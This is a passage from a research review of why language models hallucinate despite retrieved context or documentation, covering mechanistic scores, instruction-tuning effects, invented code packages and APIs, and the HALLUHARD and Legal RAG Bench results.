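*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) notes that copying involves both selecting a source and transferring its content, so an attention head could select the right word and still fail to pass it on. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who found that heads favouring the context and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. They also found that the combined effect of several interventions isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. Later layers use the output of earlier ones, so changing one contribution can change others.

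### Measuring the two contributions

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied responses that contained hallucinations even though the retrieved text was accurate and relevant. They mainly used Llama 2 7B and a collection of its responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. They calculated two scores for each response.

The external context score is meant to show how much an attention head helps the model use the passage. For each new token, it takes the 10% of passage tokens to which the head gives the most weight, averages the model's final internal representations of them, and compares the result with the representation of the new token:

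external context score = cosine similarity(average of attended tokens, new token)

The parametric knowledge score is meant to show how much stored knowledge a feed-forward layer adds. It converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next word just before and just after the layer, and measures how far they differ:

parametric knowledge score = Jensen–Shannon divergence(probabilities before, probabilities after)

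Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, so the score measures how much a layer changes the prediction. Some of that change could come from grammar or from processing the passage. Sun and colleagues describe both scores as approximations.

The first results are correlations. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the external context score was higher on average for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. In the later feed-forward layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher for hallucinated responses. The heads most strongly correlated with hallucination also tended to be copying heads. These patterns fit the idea that stored knowledge overrides the passage, but they could also arise if difficult questions caused both the unusual scores and the hallucinations.

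Sun and colleagues also checked whether the heads had attended to the wrong part of the passage. GPT-4o was used to assess the hallucinated cases, and in 77.5% of them it found that the text with the most attention contained the information that showed the response was wrong. Most of the errors therefore seem to arise after the model has found the relevant text. This result is also observational, and it depends on GPT-4o's assessments being accurate.

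In one further experiment, the researchers replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise. In another, they multiplied the output of five later feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to comparable heads and layers did. This shows that the chosen components matter for producing truthful text, but the experiments don't measure how often those components cause hallucinations in normal use.

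A milder intervention, called AARF, addresses that question more directly. As the model writes, AARF calculates each token's hallucination risk by adding up weighted parametric knowledge scores and subtracting weighted external context scores. When the risk is high, it strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers. GPT-4o rated the resulting responses more truthful than the model's ordinary ones, which Sun and colleagues describe as a reduction in hallucination "to a certain extent".

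In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated the same two scores for a newer and much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about companies' financial reports. Their evidence is purely correlational. Later feed-forward layers again had higher scores in hallucinated responses, and attention heads had lower ones, but the link with copying heads did not reappear.

A classifier trained on these scores caught 90% of Qwen's hallucinated responses, and 64% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. On answers written by GPT-4.1 mini, it caught 94%, and 63% of its flags were correct. A cheap open model can therefore check the output of a closed one for hallucinations. But this result also weakens the mechanistic interpretation, because the scores came from running the answers through Qwen and can't show what happened inside GPT-4.1 mini. The scores may mostly measure whether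 an answer resembles the passage. Tan and colleagues' external context score compares the meaning of each sentence in the answer with the part of the passage that gets the most attention, so an unsupported sentence will often score low whatever caused it.

Other interventions have changed which source a model follows. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) summarises several, including work by Jin and colleagues, who shifted models towards the prompt or memory by removing selected attention heads. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Minder, Du and colleagues trained models to use one source or the other on request. They then found a single direction in one layer's activations, and moving the activations along it gradually changes how much the model relies on the prompt. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, although the special training may have made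 the control simpler than it is in an ordinary chatbot. *To Copy or Not to Copy* also reports that copying from the prompt is easier to induce than recall from memory. If that holds generally, it will be easier to make a model follow a passage than to make it resist a false one.

### How training shifts the balance

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to carry out requests, first raises and then lowers how often models follow supplied text that contradicts what they have learned. They gave models passages that contradicted well-known facts and counted how often the answer followed the passage. For Llama 2 7B, this share rose from 30% to 60% early in instruction tuning and then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared in two other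 model families and with three sets of training data.

Models also favored what they had learned over the prompt in tasks other than question answering. In one task, they had to write a phrase that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy". As training went on, they increasingly gave the saying's usual ending, "fonder", instead.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to training examples in which the passage repeats what the model already knows. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, a model has to read the passage to name her instrument, but if the passage says the same about Einstein, the model can answer from the passage or from memory.

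In standard training, each example pushes up the correct answer's score by 1 minus the probability the model gives that answer. Early on, the model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.1 for Emmy and 0.6 for Einstein. The pushes are then 0.9 and 0.4, so the Emmy examples dominate and the model learns to read the answer from the prompt. Later, the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.9, which makes the pushes 0.02 and 0.1. The Einstein examples then dominate, and the model can improve on them by relying more on memory.

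The researchers proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer model, and they tested other explanations on real models. Removing training facts that overlapped with the test did not prevent the fall. Neither did training only on examples that came with a passage, nor telling the model to prioritize the passage.

Their measure counts an answer as a success when it follows a false passage. A lower score is therefore a drawback for someone who supplies a new and correct document, though it helps when a search returns a faulty page. The models date from 2023, and the much larger commercial models in *ClashEval* rarely overrode correct pages, so the problem may be smaller in current systems.

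Wang, Bai and colleagues also found that instruction tuning can make models worse at using text supplied by the user (*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, 2025). Few examples in the three instruction datasets they examined depended on such text, which may lead models to give it less weight. As a remedy, they marked the examples that did with a special token during training. Adding the token to a prompt then increased the model's attention to the supplied text.

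In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training the small chatbot Vicuna-7B only on examples that depend on supplied text made it more faithful to that text but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Shorter responses explained only part of the drop.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that among six models, those that copied more from the supplied text hallucinated less. To test whether copying caused the difference, they trained models to quote the text. They first prompted models to build answers from sentences in the text, sometimes with short transitions between them. They then used these answers as the preferred responses in preference training, with ordinary answers among the rejected ones.

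After training on only 365 questions and passages, Llama 3 8B scored 92.8% on a test with counterfactual passages. The best competing method, trained on 18,000 examples, scored 80.2%. Long and colleagues compared the models' internal states before and after training and found that their representation of the passage had barely changed, but their confidence in stored knowledge had fallen. The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that lower confidence caused the improvement.

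The 92.8% is the share of answers that agreed with passages containing deliberate falsehoods. The trained models also did better than competing methods on unaltered passages, so the training would suit a tool that answers questions about a contract or a patient's records. In a chatbot that searches the open web, the same training could lead the model to repeat more falsehoods. To find out, a tester could give the model questions it answers correctly from memory, each with a page that gives a false answer, and count the wrong answers before and after the training.

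## Software documentation in the prompt

When a software library changes after a model's training ends, the model's training data can conflict with the current documentation. Programmers can paste the current manual into the prompt, but the model may still write the code it learned in training. Code is a useful test case because a program can often detect fabrication by checking whether a package, function or argument exists.

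### Invented packages, imports and calls

Programmers install packages of ready-made code, also called libraries, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. They then import the parts they need and call the functions. A library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions it offers and the arguments each accepts. The HALLUHARD benchmark, by Fan and colleagues, checks code for three kinds of hallucination.

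| Kind | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | `pip install pandas-pro==9.4.1` | No such package exists |
| Invented import | `from numpy import dataframe` | NumPy exists but has no `dataframe` |
| Invented call | `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | The function exists but doesn't accept that argument |

A user can cause such an invention by naming something that doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a nonexistent npm package, fooled 16 of 17 models. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls this induced hallucination, as opposed to natural hallucination, in which the model invents the false name itself. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example of natural hallucination.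 When asked for Python packages that work with a weather centre's tools, Llama 3.1 8B listed real packages such as `cffi` alongside the invented `pyeawr`.

Mechanical checks can be wrong too. Earlier studies looked up each recommended package name in a registry and counted it as invented if it was missing. But registries don't list modules that come with the language, such as Python's `math`. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that this mistake had inflated the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests functions, counts a function as present in a version of a library only if the documentation lists it and it can be found in the library at runtime.

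### How a correct memory becomes wrong

The plotting library Seaborn long used an argument called `bw` to set how smooth a violin plot looked. From version 0.13.0, programmers are supposed to use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for a plot using version 0.13.0. The model remembered the outdated argument and wrote `bw=1.5`, which failed their test.

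Old code stays online for years, so a model's training data may contain many more examples of an old function call than of its replacement. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites earlier work that identified the age of the training data as the main reason models use deprecated functions, which library maintainers advise against using and often plan to remove.

Deprecated functions and arguments usually still work, as `bw` does in version 0.13.0, so a test that only runs the code will miss them. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores code twice, once accepting deprecated functions and once rejecting them. The gap between the two scores was smallest, at 3.66 points, for models that had retrieved documentation.

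### CloudAPIBench, 2024

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks that each require one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. A call is valid if its arguments fit a dummy function built from the official documentation. The researchers called a function rare if it appeared at most 10 times in a large public collection of code, and frequent if it appeared more than 100 times.

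| Documentation given to GPT-4o | Valid calls, rare functions | Medium | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 78.7% | 93.7% |
| One retrieved page for every task | 47.9% | 53.3% | 54.6% |
| A retrieved page only when the model seemed unsure | 55.4% | 82.0% | 94.2% |

The 39-point fall for frequent functions came from bad retrieval. Jain and colleagues had set the search to return the right page only half the time. If GPT-4o made about 95% of the frequent calls correctly with the right page, it must have made only about 14% correctly with the wrong one. The model had instructions to use the page as a reference, so it may simply have followed them. A valid call to the wrong function also counted as a failure, so the fall doesn't measure how many more functions the model invented.

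When the prompt always included the right documentation page, the small model StarCoder2-3B went from 41.8% valid calls to 88.8% across all tasks. Listing only the function's name and arguments raised the rate to 86.8% and took about 53 tokens, compared with 685 for the full page. A description of the function in words raised it only to 53.2%. For frequent functions, the search had to return the right page more than 80% of the time before this model did as well as it did without documentation.

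In the last row of the table, the model first wrote the call from memory. The system fetched a page only if the function wasn't in its index or if the model's confidence was below 0.8, where

confidence = lowest probability among the tokens of the function's name

For GPT-4o, this triggered a search on 51% of the tasks with rare functions and 3% of those with frequent ones.

### Unfamiliar libraries

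*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on less common Python libraries. Each task left out one line of code and gave the expected output. On the data library Ibis, the models solved 19% of tasks on average without documentation, 57% with five retrieved pages and 74% with the right page alone. On the popular library pandas, the figures were 56%, 80% and 91%. Across all tasks on the less common libraries, adding five retrieved pages turned one Qwen model's failure into a success on about 45% and its success into a failure on about 4%.

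These gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers made each task from the example code on the function's own page, so a model given that page could copy the answer. In a fairer test, they used 133 functions from another library, Ivy, and gave the models the right page with a different example.

| Model | No documentation | Page with a different example | Same page without the example |
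|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% |

Documentation still helped every model, but the two weakest did more than 10 points better without the example. Models often copied details from the example that didn't suit the task. In one case, the task needed the setting `'SAME'`, the example used `'VALID'`, and the larger Qwen model wrote `'VALID'`. It got the call right after the researchers added four examples, two with each setting. The last model in the table, which reasons before it answers, was the only one that did better with the example.

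The benefit was much smaller when models had to write whole functions. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two libraries too new for them to know well, first with no documentation and then with exact specifications of every function needed, so retrieval could not fail. With the specifications, DeepSeek-V3's first-attempt success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.0% on one library and from 27.2% to 37.9% on the other.

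Many of the remaining failures came from misusing real functions rather than inventing them. In one, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B called `ndonnx.multiply` without first converting its input to the required type, although the prompt described both the requirement and the conversion function. In another, it called `ndonnx.where` with one argument instead of three. The specifications gave each function's signature and purpose, but a signature doesn't show how to combine several functions.

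Full documentation doesn't guarantee working code either. When Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 one library's complete documentation in the prompt and asked it to write 200 practice problems with solutions, 46% had obvious runtime errors, many of them caused by nonexistent functions or misuse of real ones. The researchers then ran such problems to filter them and fine-tuned models on the ones that worked, which raised success rates by 13.5 to 31.7 points over the same models with no documentation. As in the experiments with invented facts, training worked well when the examples showed how to use the new knowledge.

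### Documentation for the right version

Misra and colleagues tested how models handle version changes, using 328 Python tasks that each name a library version and include tests that run the code. Most of the versions were old enough to be in the models' training data, so the difficulty was telling them apart. Adding three retrieved documentation pages to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 58.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 56.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.0% to 56.7%. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, so the right pages would probably have raised success rates more.

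Documentation for the wrong version can be worse than none. The old Seaborn manual accurately describes `bw`, but a model that follows it when writing for version 0.13.0 will use a deprecated argument, and the code will fail in any later version that has removed it. The manual resembles the out-of-scope passages in *MisleadQA*, which were true but concerned the wrong date or place. Library and function names are often the same in both versions, so a search engine has little basis for choosing the right page unless it is given the user's installed version.

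*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang et al., 2026) tested 11 older models on 270 changes to Python libraries made after the models were trained. When the prompt contained only a short note about the change, 74.6% of the models' programs made some use of it, and 42.6% of those ran. When the prompt also contained the full documentation, the figures were 92.9% and 66.4%. Multiplying each pair shows that the share of all programs that used the change and ran rose from about 32% to 62%. No model was tested without the note, so the study doesn't measure the full effect of supplying information.

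Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share of code that ran to about 74%. Most of the improvement came from the check. Ashik and colleagues then used an AI judge to sort the remaining failures. They report that when a model failed to use a newly added function, it used an invented one instead 63% of the time. But models failed to use a new function only about 19 times in 1,067 attempts, so they replaced a documented new function with an invented one in about 1% of attempts.

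Models much more often chose the right function but got its details wrong. Of the 781 programs that used the change but didn't run, 26.6% had wrong arguments and 16% relied on behaviour that the function doesn't have. In one case, GPT-4o mini chose the right SciPy function but gave it a rule called `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`. Nearly half of the 781 failures were unrelated to the change.

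Models had the most trouble with existing functions whose arguments or behaviour had changed. For these functions, full documentation even lowered the share of GPT-4o mini's programs that ran, from 77.7% to 70.2%. When a function's name is familiar, models seem to revert to the usage they learned in training. When asked to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `unique` and named a variable `unique_values`. It did this even with the documentation in its prompt and after instructions to check its work. The code probably runs, since `unique` still exists, so the error counts as ignoring the documentation rather than inventing a function.

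Knowledge from training can also protect a model from faulty documentation. When Chen and colleagues added a false prefix to function names in the example code, GPT-4o mini's success rate fell by 37% of its original level on the less common libraries, but by only 1% on pandas.

### Web search in HALLUHARD

The coding part of HALLUHARD tests more recent models and lets them look up documentation themselves. It has 200 tasks across four programming languages. Another model asks two follow-up questions about each task, so each tested model gives 600 responses. GPT-5-mini, with web search, judges the responses and counts a whole response as a hallucination if it contains even one invented package, import or call.

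| Language | GPT-5.2-thinking, without / with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without / with search |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir | 35.0% / 18.0% | 23.3% / 32.0% |
| Python | 30.0% / 11.3% | 20.0% / 22.0% |
| R | 29.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 30.0% |
| Scala | 34.0% / 16.0% | 29.3% / 32.0% |
| All | 32.2% / 15.8% | 25.7% / 29.0% |

Search roughly halved GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate, which fell in every language. Opus 4.5's rate rose by 3.3 percentage points with search, or 20 more responses out of 600, 13 of them in Elixir.

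The sample is large enough to show that search helped GPT-5.2-thinking, but not that it harmed Opus 4.5. If the 600 responses were independent, the 95% margin of error on each change would be about 5 points. But each conversation contributes three responses, which may share the same mistake, so the margin could be as much as 9 points. GPT-5.2-thinking's drop of 16.4 points is well outside even the wider margin, while Opus 4.5's rise is within it. The difference between the two changes, almost 20 points, is also too large to plausibly be due to chance.

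It is unclear why search helped GPT-5.2-thinking so much more than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a lower hallucination rate without search, but that rate still had room to fall, since GPT-5.2-thinking reached 15.8% with search. Search also lowered Opus 4.5's rate in the benchmark's other three subjects, so the model isn't generally bad at using it.

The models may have searched at different times or found different pages. Fan and colleagues used each company's default search settings, so they compared two products as well as two models. A search can also return tutorials for an old version. In Misra and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4o agent that could search the web but not run code solved 24–34% of the tasks, depending on the search tool, compared with 49% for GPT-4o answering directly. The agent also differed in other ways, so search may not have caused the whole drop.

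Longer answers could also explain the rise for Opus 4.5. A single error makes the whole response count as wrong, and longer responses are more likely to contain one, as with summaries. If each call had a 1% chance of being invented, going from 30 calls per response to 34 would produce almost the whole increase.

Errors by the automatic judge are another possible cause. Fan and colleagues compared its judgments with human ones on research and legal answers, but not on code. If search led Opus 4.5 to recommend obscure but real packages, the judge might have failed to find some of them and marked them as invented. Running the install commands and imports from both sets of responses would show which packages and imports are real.

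The questions themselves may lead models to invent answers. One question calls for five Scala libraries that perform a specialised networking task. A model that can recall only three may make up two more. Similarly, Naboulsi found that asking for at least two citations led to more fabricated ones. Search can help by finding the missing libraries, if they exist.

### Checking the code after the model writes it

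Adding information about real packages to the prompt doesn't reliably stop a model from inventing others. Djire and colleagues added registry information to the prompts of eight small open models in four programming languages, and the share of invented packages fell in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. A few package descriptions show that those packages exist, but not that another name is missing from the registry. Looking up a name in the registry after the model has written it shows whether it is missing.

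Running the code can help more than documentation. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, models that failed a task got a second attempt, with the error from a simple test added to the prompt. This raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 63.4%, compared with 58.5% with retrieved documentation instead. The comparison somewhat favours the second attempt, because the test also revealed part of what the code was supposed to do.

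Neither a registry lookup nor a test install is a safe check on its own when a model has invented the package. An attacker can register a name that models often make up and publish harmful code under it, a practice called slopsquatting. The lookup then succeeds, and the install can run the attacker's code.

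## Retrieval switched on and off, and which step causes the remaining errors

With web search, models can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and that GPT-4o Search Preview, an older model, reached 90%. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions contain errors, so a perfect model would score about 97%. Search has even fewer errors to fix on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, because GPT-5 models have had hallucination rates of about 1% on it without browsing.

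Even with search, models make many more errors on HALLUHARD, a benchmark that covers law, scientific research, medicine and coding. On the coding questions, search roughly halved one model's hallucination rate and had no clear effect on another's.

### How HALLUHARD checks a claim

HALLUHARD has 950 opening questions, 250 in each of those three subjects and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from a 2025 study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. In one question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and the model must say whether a witness may testify that the mechanic had planned to be in a distant city. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from official guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of papers published by 2023. Half of those papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30.

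As in the coding part, each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the three subjects and sampled up to five claims from each answer. An automatic judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, then worked through four steps:

1. Extract each claim together with the source cited for it.
2. Search the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and stop when there is enough.
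3. Download full web pages and PDFs, and keep the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. Decide whether the cited source exists and has the right details, and whether it supports the claim.

A claim that fails either check in the last step counts as a hallucination. The second check catches errors that a reader would easily miss. For example, one model claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the real paper that introduced the test, but according to that paper, the answers must not change over time.

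Two postgraduates spent about 10 hours checking about 120 research claims by hand. The judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question, so some of these decisions are hard even for people.

### Results with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without search. They left out Gemini's search because their judge could not open the links it returned. The open models had no built-in search to test.

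| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, without / with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without / with search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% / 35.6% | 44.8% / 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% / 52.6% | 84.0% / 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% / 48.8% | 85.6% / 29.2% |
| Average, including coding | 53.8% / 38.2% | 60.0% / 30.2% |

The averages mix two measures, because the coding rate is the share of responses that contain an error and the other rates are shares of claims. Excluding coding, GPT-5.2-thinking's average falls from 60.9% without search to 45.7% with it, and Opus 4.5's falls from 71.5% to 30.6%.

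The 86% of Opus 4.5's medical statements counted as hallucinations when it answered from memory can include true ones, because the judge doesn't mark truth separately. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the model cites a guideline that doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Citing a source from memory is much harder for models than recalling a fact, since they keep little usable record of where they learned it. With search, a model can copy the title and address of a page it has just found. Part of the improvement therefore comes from better citations, and the test can't show how much comes from fewer false statements.

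Search did not clearly change GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on the legal questions. The rate rose 2.1 points, well within the margin of error of at least 3.4 points.

The amount of thinking made more difference. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on the legal questions was 46.4% with no thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high effort. At high effort, its rate without search was lower than either model's rate with search at its default setting.

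Fan and colleagues don't explain the legal result. Many of the questions, like the one about the mechanic, apply a general rule to invented facts. No web page contains the answer, and a model has probably seen the rule many times in training, so search has less to add. But Opus 4.5's rate on the same questions fell by almost 12 points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

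For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. A claim that fails either check counts towards the overall rate. The last column shows that rate minus the rate of false references, which leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Model | False reference | Claim not supported by the cited source | Real reference, unsupported claim |
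|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the false references for both models. This accounts for almost all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement, since its share of claims in the last column fell by only 1 point. For Opus 4.5, that share fell by half.

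Search greatly increased the number of claims with a real reference, so it is fairer to read the last column as a share of those claims. Search cut the unsupported share from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

The difference between the models may come from what they cite. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model might therefore find and cite the right paper with only its title and a short extract in the prompt, and fill in the missing details from memory.

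The judge may also overstate GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of unsupported claims. It reads only about 1,500 words of the material it has downloaded, so it can miss the one line or table in a long paper that supports a claim. Even if every disagreement between the judge and the human checkers was a false alarm, the rates of unsupported claims with search would still be roughly 40% for GPT-5.2-thinking and 17% for Opus 4.5.

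In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates also rose as conversations continued. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones. The prompt for each new answer includes the whole conversation, so a reference that the model invented from memory becomes supplied text. Fan and colleagues think that models build on these mistakes, but later questions might simply be harder. Correcting the false references before asking the next question would test their explanation.

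### When the search misses the passage

HALLUHARD's models chose their own searches, so its results don't show whether errors came from bad searching or bad reading. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, varied the search and answering models independently. They split a reference book on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria into 4,876 passages and wrote 100 questions, each based on one passage but worded as differently from it as possible. They then paired three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a search can match by meaning, with two answering models.

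For each answer, they recorded three things:

- whether the search had found the passage on which the question was based;
- whether the answer agreed with an expert's answer;
- whether the retrieved passages supported it.

GPT-5.2 judged the last two. Butler and Butler call an answer a hallucination if the retrieved passages don't support it, even when it is correct. Under this report's definitions, that is a faithfulness error.

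| Embedding model | Passage found | Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct / unsupported | GPT-5.2, correct / unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% / 5% | 93% / 3% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% / 4% | 76% / 13% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% / 8% | 73% / 18% |

With poorer search, both models gave 17 to 20 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. The effect on unsupported answers differed much more between the models. GPT-5.2 gave 3 per 100 with the best search and 13 to 18 with the other two, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 4 to 8 with all three. The effect of changing the answering model depended on the search (p = 0.017). GPT-5.2 may be more likely to fill gaps when the retrieved passages don't help.

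The two weaker embedding models found the passage labelled as correct about equally often, but answers were unsupported 8.5% of the time with one and 13% with the other, averaged over both answering models. How often they found that passage can't explain the difference. The difference may be chance, since there were only 100 questions, or the two models may have retrieved different kinds of irrelevant text.

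Butler and Butler conclude that most hallucinations in the legal RAG systems that companies deploy come from failed retrieval. Their results support this for GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When GPT-5.2 used Gemini Embedding 001 for retrieval, better search would have removed 15 of its 18 unsupported answers. Although their conclusion is about deployed systems, Butler and Butler tested a bare pipeline with default settings. They disclose that they founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 Embedder.

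Many wrong answers in this test agreed with the passages the model had retrieved. With Text Embedding 3 Large, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 23 questions but gave only 4 unsupported answers, so at least 19 of the failures were consistent with its passages. Some of the 19 may have been abstentions, which the benchmark doesn't count separately. A wrong answer that agrees with the passages could mislead a lawyer as badly as an invented one. Butler and Butler class such cases as retrieval errors if the labelled passage was missing and as reasoning errors if it was present.

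When the search misses the labelled passage, other passages in the book sometimes contain enough information to answer the question. The same pair of models answered 77 questions correctly, although the search had found the labelled passage for only 52. At least 25 correct answers therefore came without that passage. At most 4 of those were unsupported, so other passages must have contained enough information in at least 21 cases.

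There was no test without retrieval, so the results don't show how many questions the models could have answered from memory.

### When the model has the passages and still fails

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*. They argue that models ignore evidence far more often than the search fails to find it.

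They broke 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, which they call facets. A search fetched the five most similar passages for each facet. Three older models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B) then answered each facet in three ways: from the passages alone, declining if the passages contained no answer; from the passages and memory together; and from memory alone.

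Each answer to a full question received a score from 0 to 1 based on how many words it shared with the correct answer. On HotpotQA questions that link facts from different documents, adding passages raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.375 to 0.655 and Gemini's from 0.476 to 0.631. On questions that compare two things, GPT-4o mini gained only 0.042 and Gemini 0.005. Gains on the medical questions were all below 0.05.

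Passages also made some answers worse. Asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier whose title indicated castration, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" from memory but answered "Bosnian" when given the passages. Elchafei and colleagues report that answers to about 30% of questions got worse, but they attribute this to adding passages in one place and to restricting the model to the passages in another.

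All three models scored lower on the hard HotpotQA questions when restricted to the passages than when given no passages. A declined answer scores zero, but a guess from memory can get partial credit for sharing words with the correct answer, so this result is weak evidence about hallucination.

To find the source of the errors, Elchafei and colleagues compared each model's three answers to every facet. They labelled the evidence "overridden" if the model failed with the passages alone but succeeded when it could use memory. They labelled it a "failure" if the search had found nothing relevant and the model declined to answer. The table gives the share of facets with each label.

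| Model | Medical, failure / overridden | HotpotQA, failure / overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.6% / 12.5% | 14.7% / 32.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.2% / 34.4% | 2.8% / 43.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% / 38.2% | 2.0% / 47.1% |
| All | 7.0% / 28.4% | 5.8% / 42.3% |

Cases where the model overrode the retrieved evidence outnumber failed retrievals by four to one on the medical questions and seven to one on HotpotQA. But these labels don't cleanly separate search failures from model behavior. All three models answered the same facets using the same search, so the search must have failed equally often for each of them. Yet the measured rate of failed retrieval on the medical questions ranges from 0.1% to 20.6%, so most of that variation must come from how the models answered.

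A worked example in the study shows how this can happen. The question asks which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American college football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. When restricted to the passages, the model declined to answer both facets of the question, but when it could use memory, it correctly named Billy Vessels. Elchafei and colleagues label both facets "overridden" because the passages closely resembled the questions. They also note that the evidence for the second facet did not fully support the answer.

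The passages in this example covered the right subject but apparently didn't answer the question, and the model answered it from memory. The example therefore doesn't show a model ignoring evidence. If the model had failed to recall the answer, the same passages could have counted towards another category, so the label depends partly on the model's recall.

### Why the two studies disagree

Butler and Butler disagree with Elchafei and colleagues in large part because the two studies use different definitions. The table applies each study's rules to three simple cases.

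| What happened | *Legal RAG Bench* | Facet-level study |
|---|---|---|
| Related passages lack the answer, and the model correctly recalls it | Hallucination | Overridden evidence |
| The passages lack the answer, and the model invents one | Hallucination | Failed retrieval, or passages that don't support the answer |
| The passages contain the answer, but the model gives a false one from memory | Hallucination | Helpful evidence, if the model answers correctly when restricted to the passages |

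The last row is the clearest case of a model hallucinating because it ignored evidence. But the facet-level rules count evidence as "helpful" whenever a model fails from memory and succeeds with the passages alone, regardless of how it answers when it has both. The high rate of overridden evidence comes mostly from cases in the first row, where the final answer is true. *Legal RAG Bench* counts all three rows as hallucinations, so its hallucination rate overstates how often models make false statements.

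The two studies also defined a successful search differently. Butler and Butler looked for one particular passage. Elchafei and colleagues relied heavily on similarity, and by that standard almost any passage from a criminal law book would count as relevant to a criminal law question.

The choice of questions probably matters as well. HotpotQA uses facts from Wikipedia, which models often know, so they can answer correctly from memory after a poor search. They probably know much less about criminal procedure in Victoria. Models also overrode the evidence more often on HotpotQA than on the medical questions, which is consistent with their knowing more of the HotpotQA facts.

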